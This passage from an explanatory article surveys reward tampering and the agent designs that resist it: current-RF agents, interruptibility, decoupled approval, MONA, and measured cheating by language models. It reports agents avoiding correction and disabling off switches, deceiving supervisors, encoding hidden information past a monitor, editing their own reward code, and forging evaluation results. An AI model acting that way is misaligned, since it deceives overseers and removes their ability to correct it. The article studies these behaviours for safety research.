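At the start, the parameters on the board are reversed, so a rock in the goal area earns +1 and a diamond −1. If the agent sets both parameters to +1 and delivers everything, it will observe a reward of 3 per step. But under the present reward function, that outcome is worth only 2 − 1 = 1, less than the 2 for delivering only the rocks. A current-RF agent therefore has no reason to touch the parameter tiles. It would score higher if the present parameters were different, but its actions can only change later ones.

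A current-RF agent must be able to query the reward function to find out what reward a hypothetical state would get. Everitt and colleagues tested this design in a version of the board where words state the rules and the agent can push the words around. The standard agent learned to push the word that sets the reward and then collected rocks. The current-RF agent observed less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. It learned to predict the numbers of rocks and diamonds in the goal area separately, and it maximized whichever number the current rule named. Everitt and colleagues believe that most algorithms that plan with a model of the world could be converted to this design fairly easily, but that those without one may be harder to convert.

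### Protecting a goal or accepting correction

A current-RF agent may work against its own earlier actions. For example, it may push rocks into the goal area and then, after the user corrects its reward function, push them out again to make room for the diamond. Its behaviour depends on whether it plans for changes to its reward function.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will try to preserve their goals, because an agent whose goal changes will stop working towards its present one. This argument holds for a current-RF agent that plans around later changes to its reward function. On the board, such an agent predicts that visiting the user will lead it to deliver the diamond, which its present function scores at −1. So it avoids the user and delivers both rocks, protecting a wrong reward function even though it doesn't rewrite it.

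The alternative is an agent that ignores changes to its reward function when it plans. It chooses each action as if its present reward function would also govern all its later actions, so the possibility of correction doesn't affect its plans. The user tile lies on its direct route, so the agent walks over it, the user corrects the reward parameters, and the agent then delivers the diamond. The agent doesn't avoid correction, but it would have no reason to go to the user if the user stood in a far corner.

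The same indifference makes accidents more likely, because the agent would not avoid a parameter tile that lay in its way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2016 analysis of self-modifying agents by Everitt and three colleagues, which found a similar risk. An agent that judged the future by its current goal and foresaw the effects of modifying itself was safe, while an agent that ignored those effects might modify itself out of indifference. Designers therefore have to decide whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that the user can change it.

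### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

The idea of ignoring changes comes from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper about agents that a human operator sometimes has to stop. A standard agent has a reason to prevent the operator from stopping it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent receives no reward after a shutdown, its best policy is to resist shutdown whenever continuing has positive value.

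Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Although the designer's reward was correct, these interruptions change the task. They lower the average reward for working outside to 0.5, so a robot that learns from them will stay inside and sort boxes.

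Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy. Whether the robot learns from it then depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa both estimate the value of each action from the reward that follows and the value of the next action:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action the agent actually takes)

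When the operator interrupts the robot outside, its next action is to shut down, which is worth 0, instead of carrying a box, which is worth 1. Q-learning still uses 1 in its estimate, while Sarsa uses 0. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without interruptions, as long as the interruptions leave it enough chance to explore. A small change to Sarsa gives it the same property.

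In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended this analysis to any case where something overrides an agent's chosen action. They tested Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that earn more reward. "Empirical" Sarsa learns from the action the agent carries out, while "virtual" Sarsa learns from an action drawn from its policy.

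They used three small environments. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves are then random. In the third, the agent earns 3 for cheating on a real task and 2 for doing it honestly. A supervisor first simulates the agent's policy and, if the policy cheats in the simulation, aborts the real task, which gives the agent a reward of −3. The agent can also choose to do only a simulated task, where cheating earns 1.

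| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the simulating supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to cheat on the real task and fails |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries to cheat on the real task and fails |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated task and cheats there |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Is honest in simulation and cheats on the real task |

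The evolution strategy earned the most in the third environment by learning to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable there despite earning the least, because their failed attempts to cheat show the supervisor that the reward is wrong. But an algorithm that ignores the off switch also ignores the effects of the whisky. To get the right behaviour in both cases, a designer must choose which events the algorithm treats as part of the world and which it treats as changes to the agent's actions.

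Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may also naturally ignore changes to its reward function. This wouldn't make it a current-RF agent, because ordinary Q-learning still learns from whatever reward it observes. It can therefore learn that stepping on a parameter tile increases that reward.

### Tests on trained agents

A 2026 experiment confirmed this and tested a remedy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used a version of the rocks-and-diamonds board with a switch that changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A deep version of Q-learning learned to exploit the switch. Their method wraps such an algorithm in a check on what it learns from:

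1. The agent has an experience whose reward differs from what its reward model predicted.
2. The program trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It scores both resulting policies with the agent's present reward model and value estimates.
4. It keeps the experience only if the policy trained on it scores at least as high as the other.

On the board, the current reward model still gives −1 for a rock, so a policy that has learned to push rocks scores badly, and the program discards the experience that led to it. The copies have to train for more than one step because the agent's behaviour changes only once its value estimates are higher for the new behaviour, and by then that behaviour would pass the check.

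Agents with this check did about as well as agents trained on the true reward across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, while agents without it exploited the flaws. Opryshko and colleagues also examined penalties for departing from a safe policy, like those of Laidlaw and colleagues. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, they found no penalty strength at which the policy trained on the true reward ranked above both the safe starting policy and the policy that exploited the switch.

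The check gave protection only when the researchers first trained the reward model on data without any hacking, which for the gridworlds meant removing the switch or its equivalent. With this data, freezing the reward model worked as well as the check in five of the seven tasks, so much of the protection came from the clean data. The check mattered when the reward model contained errors. In Absent Supervisor, for example, agents with a frozen reward model but no check exploited the supervisor's absence.

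The paper also proves that if the agent's scores are within ε of the true returns, the check rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. But if the initial scores are badly wrong, the check can entrench them, just as an agent can entrench a wrong reward function by protecting it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses that weakness by constructing goals that lead agents to accept updates. In one fruit-gathering test, a standard agent rejected 95% of updates to its goal, and a small reward for updates made almost no difference. An agent with a transformed goal accepted 98% and rejected none.

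### Learning what the user wants

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function cannot prepare for a correction. It may do something irreversible that the user would have told it to avoid a moment later. *Direct learning* lets an agent plan for corrections without a reason to resist them. The agent maximizes the intended reward, Σ R(Sₜ; Θ∗), although it doesn't know Θ∗, and treats everything the user provides as evidence:

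P(Θ∗ | data) ∝ P(Θ∗) × P(data | Θ∗).

The agent can't gain by stepping on the parameter tiles, because they don't affect what the user wants. But it can gain by visiting the user. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds but not rocks or rocks but not diamonds. If it delivers the diamond or both rocks without asking, the expected reward is 0, because it may be delivering the wrong thing. If it asks first, it will earn either 1 for the diamond or 2 for the rocks on each later step, which averages 1.5. So it goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that the user wants diamonds, and delivers the diamond.

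The program's predictions have to include what the agent will later learn about its goal. Everitt and colleagues warn against a simpler program that judges all plans by its best guess of the goal from the data so far. Such an agent would ignore later changes to its goal and have no reason to ask about it.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes direct learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions, and parameters that only the human knows. The human therefore has a reason to teach the robot about these parameters, and the robot has a reason to learn them.

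Solving the game exactly takes a lot of computation because, in the original method, each step of the joint plan specifies what the human would do for every possible reward function. With 5 possible actions and 10 possible reward functions, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, such plans for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) uses the fact that the human knows the reward to reduce this computation exponentially. The method also relaxes the assumption that the human acts rationally. In the larger problems it made solvable, the human's best strategy included actions that taught the robot, and the robot received more reward by interpreting them as teaching.

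Direct learning is very sensitive to the prior, P(Θ∗), and the likelihood, P(data | Θ∗). Because the agent never observes Θ∗, it can't learn from data how the user's feedback relates to Θ∗, so the designer has to specify that relationship. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model of a person, which doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. If the likelihood treats every message as the user's own, the agent may learn from a message that it wrote itself. But if the agent wrongly judges a real correction to be uninformative, it will ignore the correction.

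Even with a correct likelihood, the agent has a reason to influence the user's feedback to make it more informative. The user usually wants this, since it leads the agent to ask questions. But Everitt and colleagues point out that it could also lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

### Learning processes that an agent can steer

Other learning processes let the agent influence which reward function it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Succeeding as a banker earns a reward of 10, and succeeding as a doctor earns 1.

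If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might have. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

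An agent may also avoid learning. In a gridworld version, a robot can ask a parent or go straight to the money or the stethoscope, and each move reduces its reward by 0.1. If it asks nobody, its goal still weights the two careers equally. When the robot knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money. This earned 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under its own mixed goal but −0.1 under the correct reward, compared with 0.9 for fetching the stethoscope.

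Preventing rigging does not remove every incentive to tamper. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can take an action that reverses the reward, so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is not riggable. But the program gains by reversing its reward, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

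Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change. The child's process has this property if the parents always agree, because asking either one only reveals what both already think. Direct learning has it too, since the user's intention is fixed in the model.

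### Rewards the user would have given

A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a *counterfactual reward*. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is told to maximize the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, so it can write in a high reward itself. If the agent is instead told to maximize the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

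In general, the designer chooses a safe policy that has little influence on the user. The agent predicts the reward parameters Θ̃ₜ that would have resulted from following that policy, and chooses its real actions to maximize Σ R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ). On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the safe policy could be to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user sets the parameters, it can predict that the user would have set them to reward diamonds, so it delivers the diamond.

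Armstrong and colleagues tested this in the career gridworld, with each parent equally likely to give either answer. The safe policy was to visit the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and earned a correct reward of 2.45 on average. The counterfactual agent asked the mother and earned 5.0.

With this design, the designer does not need to specify a likelihood if the agent can learn how the user's corrections arise and if they would arise the same way under the safe policy. However, the agent ignores any correction that the safe policy would not have led to. For example, a user might correct the reward function after seeing the agent break a vase. If the safe policy would have broken nothing, the user would have made no correction, so the agent carries on as before.

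Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To avoid this, the designer must define in advance what counts as, for example, asking a parent. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns what the user wants but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function. Another approach, decoupled approval, changes how training collects feedback.

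### Three assumptions about the reward function

Each of these designs depends on assumptions about the reward function, or, in direct learning, about the user's feedback.

- **The reward function is private**, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it. An agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.
- **It is uninformative about the world**, so the agent can't use it to predict what will happen. This fails if the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, because the agent could then change the function just to see the reaction. An agent that ignores later changes doesn't have this incentive.
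- **It depends only on the state of the world**, and not on the reward parameters themselves. This would fail if, for instance, the function gave a bonus whenever the rock parameter was +1. Even a current-RF agent would then have a reason to step on the tile.

Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions may not hold fully in many settings. They also assume that the user has a single fixed intention, unlike Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example.

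### Rewards based on histories and beliefs

A current-RF agent can still tamper with its inputs, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed sequence of choices reliably does the task, a history-based reward can require exactly that sequence. On the fake-diamonds board, the agent would get a reward only if it stepped up, then stepped right to push the diamond into the goal area, and then stopped. It would get no reward if it visited the tile with the fake diamonds.

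This shows that a suitable reward exists, but a designer who knows the right sequence could program that sequence directly. A useful reward would have to recognize success however the agent achieves it. A history-based reward also doesn't prevent reward function tampering, because the original function can't penalize the agent once the agent has replaced it.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can still believe that the goal area is empty, in which case its reward would be 0.

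Hibbard proved that one simple agent of this kind refuses the delusion box. Its world has three variables, each true or false. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a predictable pattern, but each step has a 1% chance that the pattern slips. If the agent used the box to replace its observations with invented ones, it couldn't see the slips. After 50 steps there is about a 40% chance that at least one has happened, so the agent's estimates would get worse and its expected reward would fall.

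Hibbard notes that this argument requires some randomness, because an agent that has learned the rules of a deterministic world no longer needs to observe it. He also relies on examples instead of a proof for all such agents.

The reward function must also identify the relevant part of the agent's beliefs, which can be difficult. If the reward is 1 when John Smith is healthy, something in the agent's learned model must correspond to John Smith and to his health. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one model would reward the opposite behaviour with the other. The agent could also exploit errors in how the function interprets its beliefs. Those beliefs may be the internal activity of a neural network, which is much harder to interpret than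 two numbers.

Further training or tampering can also change the agent's predictive model. As with reward functions, an agent that plans around such changes may try to preserve its model, while one that ignores them has no reason to influence it. But even with a stable model, the agent's beliefs can't represent whether it has done the task if its observations never reveal this.

Opryshko and colleagues encountered this problem in Tomato Watering, where one cell makes all the tomatoes look watered. Their check worked there only because they gave the program a model that tracked the tomatoes' real state, so its success is not evidence that an agent can learn such a model by itself.

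### The designs compared

The table shows what each design does on the board. The first five rows use the version with the reward tiles, and the last two use the version with the fake diamonds.

| Design | What it maximizes | What it does on the board | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) | Rewrites the parameters and delivers everything | Gains by tampering |
| Current-RF, plans around changes | Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) | Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | Protects a wrong reward function |
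| Current-RF, ignores changes | Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), as if its goal will never change | Walks past the user and delivers the diamond | Neither seeks corrections nor prevents accidents |
| Direct learning | Σ R(Sₜ; Θ∗), averaged over its beliefs about Θ∗ | Goes to the user, then delivers the diamond | Needs the right prior and likelihood |
| Counterfactual reward | Σ R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ) | Predicts the user's correction and delivers the diamond | May ignore real corrections |
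| History-based reward | A score for all actions and observations so far | Delivers the real diamond | The reward is hard to write |
| Belief-based reward | A score for the agent's beliefs | Delivers the real diamond | The beliefs must be accurate and readable |

Designers can combine these designs. For example, a current-RF agent that ignores changes to its reward function can also use a belief-based reward, and under the three assumptions it would have no incentive for either kind of tampering. The proofs concern what an agent gains according to its objective, so they hold no matter how capable the agent is, but only if it maximizes that objective. The experiments so far have used small games and simulated robots.

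None of these designs corrects a wrong description of the task. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave that problem open. A current-RF agent whose reward function is the score in CoastRunners would not tamper with the score, but it would still circle in the lagoon. Opryshko and colleagues make the same point about their own check, which would allow the circling if the reward model had already learned to give high reward for hitting the targets.

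## Training methods that separate acting from being scored

Current-RF optimization and related designs change what an agent maximizes. Engineers can also keep an ordinary learning algorithm and change the feedback it learns from. Normally an agent takes an action and then receives a score for it, so an action that corrupts the score also corrupts the evidence of whether that action was good. Several training methods separate taking an action from having it scored.

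### States that are the only evidence about themselves

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a household robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which makes the sensor show the maximum reward. They model such cases with a *corrupt reward MDP*. Every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In the shower, this function returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The model also covers faulty reward functions, such as the score in CoastRunners.

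If there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 for both showering and baking cakes. In one world, the true reward is 0 for showering and 1 for baking. In another, the true rewards are reversed, and a different corruption produces the same observations. The robot can't tell these worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and doing better in one means doing worse in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this argument to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

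Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough to fix this. Even if at most two states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, an agent choosing among 20 risky states can lose an average of 0.95 per step. This holds even for an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. Each state is *self-observing*, meaning that the agent learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, so no other state can provide evidence that the shower's observed reward is too high.

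With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can also learn about the reward of states it isn't in. Suppose there are only two rooms, a kitchen and a shower, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one room corrupts the readings taken there. Without decoupled feedback, the robot can read each room's reward only from inside that room. If it reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0 if the shower is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the kitchen is. With decoupled feedback, the robot can ask about both rooms from either room. If it gets 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower each time, those values must be right, because otherwise both rooms would be corrupt.

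More generally, when at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every state's true reward if it can observe each reward either from a state known not to be corrupt or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q readings are wrong, so the majority is right. Careful human evaluations in a laboratory could meet the first condition. Observing a person's actions may meet neither, since those actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

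The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is and not on what the feedback is about. That is plausible for a faulty sensor, but not for a person who is wrong about showers whichever room the agent is in.

An agent that has only ordinary rewards can still limit the damage from corrupt rewards by quantilizing, or picking at random among states with high observed reward. Its average regret is at most about 0.06 if no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses. On a small board with four good tiles and one corrupt tile, Q-learning averaged a true reward of 0.009, while quantilizing agents averaged 0.67 to 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agents averaged 0.05 to 0.38.

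### Scoring a different action from the one taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to individual actions. Its agents learn from *approval*, a supervisor's rating of how good an action would be, given all its later consequences. Because the rating already covers the future, the agent can choose the action with the highest approval at each step, which is equivalent to setting the discount rate γ to 0.

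If the supervisor rated each action before the agent carried it out, no action could corrupt its own rating, but the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. *Decoupled approval* avoids the wait. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out action a, the supervisor rates action b, and training uses the rating to make b more or less likely.

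In the policy-gradient version, each update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

score × ∇log π(b),

where ∇log π(b) is the direction that makes b more likely. Let δ(b) be the supervisor's real rating, and suppose that tampering adds a constant c to whatever score arrives. Since a and b are independent, the expected update is

E[δ(b) ∇log π(b)] + c π(tamper) × E[∇log π(b)].

The first term is the update without any tampering. The second term is zero because

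E[∇log π(b)] = Σ π(b) × ∇π(b)/π(b) = ∇Σ π(b) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so an equal bonus for every rated action can't make them all more likely. Tampering makes the updates noisier but doesn't push them in any direction.

If the supervisor instead rates the action the agent takes, a and b are the same, so the agent gets the bonus only when it tampers. The second term is then c π(tamper) ∇log π(tamper), which equals c∇π(tamper) and makes tampering more likely.

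### Two actions with numbers

Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the score. The policy currently tampers 20% of the time, and its one parameter is the logarithm of the odds of tampering. For this parameter, ∇log π is 0.8 for tampering and −0.2 for working. The expected update is therefore

0.2 × 0.8 × (average score for tampering) − 0.8 × 0.2 × (average score for working),

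or 0.16 times the difference between the two average scores. A positive update makes tampering more likely.

| Feedback | Average score for tampering | Average score for working | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 0 | 1 | −0.16 |
| Rating of the action taken | 10 | 1 | +1.44 |
| Decoupled, bonus for every rating | 2 | 3 | −0.16 |
| Decoupled, bonus only when the rated action is tampering | 2 | 1 | +0.16 |

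In the third row, the agent tampers on 20% of steps no matter which action the supervisor is rating, so both averages rise by 2 and the difference between them stays the same.

In the last row, the corruption depends on the query, meaning the action under review, so the bonus raises only one of the averages and no longer cancels. Uesato and colleagues call actions with this effect *self-aggrandizing*. An assistant that persuades its user that persuasion is good would be an example. They accept that such actions probably make their assumption fail in many real settings.

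Decoupling still helps in this case if tampering is rare. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average bonus for the tampering action is 10p, which is less than the 1 for working when p is below 10%. Training then makes tampering rarer. Without decoupling, the bonus is 10 every time the agent tampers, so training reinforces tampering however rare it is. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a similar guarantee holds more generally, but they don't prove it.

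Q-learning needs a further correction. The policy changes during training, and whenever it favours tampering, the algorithm tampers more often and also queries tampering more often. High scores therefore tend to coincide with queries about tampering, even though the queries don't affect the score. The correction gives larger updates to actions that the algorithm rarely queries. With the same two ratings and bonus, the corrected algorithm reliably favoured working in 98% of 100 runs, compared with 15% without the correction and none when the supervisor rated the action taken.

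### The comparison in REALab

In the REALab platform, the agent can move the blocks that store its reward. Kumar and colleagues intended REALab as a test that a learning algorithm should pass before anyone uses that algorithm where tampering is possible. The platform measures tampering as the difference between the value the system wrote to the blocks and the value the agent later read.

This measure can't distinguish deliberate tampering from accidentally bumping into a block. Uesato and colleagues therefore included an agent with a secure reward that it couldn't alter. They counted an episode as tampered with if the difference ever exceeded 10. In their main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

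| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, rating of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, rating of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
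| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with an ordinary reward went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Penalizing tampering didn't help. The detector had stopped 98% of the episodes of a tampering agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. Agents whose supervisor rated the action taken usually collected apples, and tampered only when their route brought them next to a block. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. In a second task, the supervisor's ratings discouraged tampering, and the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. So decoupling matters most when the agent's normal route includes chances to tamper that the supervisor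 doesn't recognize.

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true reward, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. The results show that decoupled approval works when ratings are accurate and plentiful, but they don't show that people could provide such ratings. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions that the agent never carries out.

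### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Approval can also prevent schemes that take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define a multi-step reward hack as one in which at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of maximizing the whole return, a MONA agent in state s chooses the action a that maximizes

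(immediate reward for a) + (overseer's forecast of how useful a will be later).

The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer expects each step to be useful. If a step secretly prepares a later exploit, the reward from that exploit is not credited to the step. In terms of causal influence diagrams, the agent can gain by influencing its present rating, but not by influencing any later state or reward. It may still try to mislead the overseer about its present action.

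The simplest of the paper's three tests is Camera Dropbox, a board with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. It is supposed to deliver only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then deliver both. If the intended route takes 5 steps and the hack takes 15 (invented figures), the total rewards are 0.95 and 1.85, so an ordinary agent learns the hack. A MONA agent loses 0.01 for blocking the camera and earns no approval for it, because blocking the camera doesn't help deliver one box.

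The other two experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, with two steps per episode. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA led to lower reward but better code.

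In the last test, the model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. By design, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while an applicant's finances indicated the correct decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant. Changing only the nationality in the application greatly reduced its score. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change made no difference to its score.

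The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, but the ordinary model still encoded it covertly. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it before training.

The comparison between the two training methods is fair because both used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier steps. But the language model tests were short and artificial. In the programming test, for instance, the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve its performance.

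### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA depends on forecasts that the overseer makes without seeing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast in the loan test with a result. A second model, which wasn't being trained, read the summary and decided on the loan, and the score for its decision served as the approval for the first model. The first model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the second model's decision. If the overseer waits for the real outcome of every action, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

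Poor forecasts reduce performance. In Camera Dropbox, the agent did the task less consistently as larger random errors were added to the forecasts. Letting it count rewards several steps ahead made up for this, but with too many steps it learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, an intermediate number of steps gave good performance without hacking. A designer who can't detect the hack would have trouble finding that number.

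In theory, a MONA agent can do better than its overseer. If the forecast is the return that an expert would earn after each action, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. If the forecast is the highest possible return, the agent's policy is optimal. But in Camera Dropbox the highest possible return comes from blocking the camera, so a perfect forecast of the implemented reward would lead the agent to block it again. The researchers avoided this by basing the forecast on the intended behaviour.

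An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, would be difficult or impossible to learn. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to its tests. Designers can make the steps smaller so that the overseer can judge each one, but more of the planning then depends on the overseer's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first.

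*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests whether a trained model can replace the overseer. Heath first checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. Their ordinary neural-network agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the task in 99.9%. These figures come from the original training runs, so the check is not an independent replication.

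Heath then trained two classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task in only 11.9% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned very little. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything will rarely hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The second classifier also needs examples of hacking to learn from, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognize a hack.

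## Cheating and tampering measured in language models

Since 2024, researchers have given language models tasks that allow cheating or tampering and measured how often the models do it. The rates range from zero to more than 90%, largely because the studies count different things under different conditions.

### From flattery to an edited reward function

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* was the first to show a language model progressing from gaming its reward to tampering with it. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks, each with a more serious way to cheat than the last. In the earliest, the model earned reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work appear finished. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, where it could edit the reward calculation to raise its reward.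 They never trained the model in this setting, so any tampering there had to carry over from the earlier tasks.

The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the edit in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no such edits in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

Echoing the user is specification gaming, and editing the code is reward function tampering. Altering the checklist is closer to input tampering, because it gives the grader false information about the work.

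The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour. Adding the usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference. Training the model not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially, but it still tampered more than a model that had not been trained on the series of tasks.

The experiment shows that tampering can emerge without direct training, but it doesn't show how often this happens in normal development. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning.

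### Shortcuts in ordinary work

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 that had not been specially trained to cheat. The tasks included cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. Every task had an honest solution, unlike the tasks with contradictory tests in ImpossibleBench. The prompt told the model to complete the task and did not mention cheating or monitoring.

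A program recorded every command and file the model used, and a grader outside the model's reach recalculated the answers. Fixed rules then checked the records for six kinds of exploit. Correctness and cheating had separate scores, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

One category is tampering, such as editing the program that checks the work. Another is trying to crash or disrupt the grader, which is attempted tampering. Three others are mostly gaming: finding the answer in files that aren't part of the task, writing code that only fits the visible tests, and exploiting a weak measure of success. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It found a file containing the answers and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight.

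The most common category, at 31% of exploits, was skipping required steps and forging their results. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the checker's code, saw that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. This resembles input tampering, because the checker was unchanged but received false information. One could also call it gaming, because the checker accepts whatever figures an agent submits.

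The benchmark also has harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. The table shows the results for six of the models. Its success rates are from the main evaluation.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
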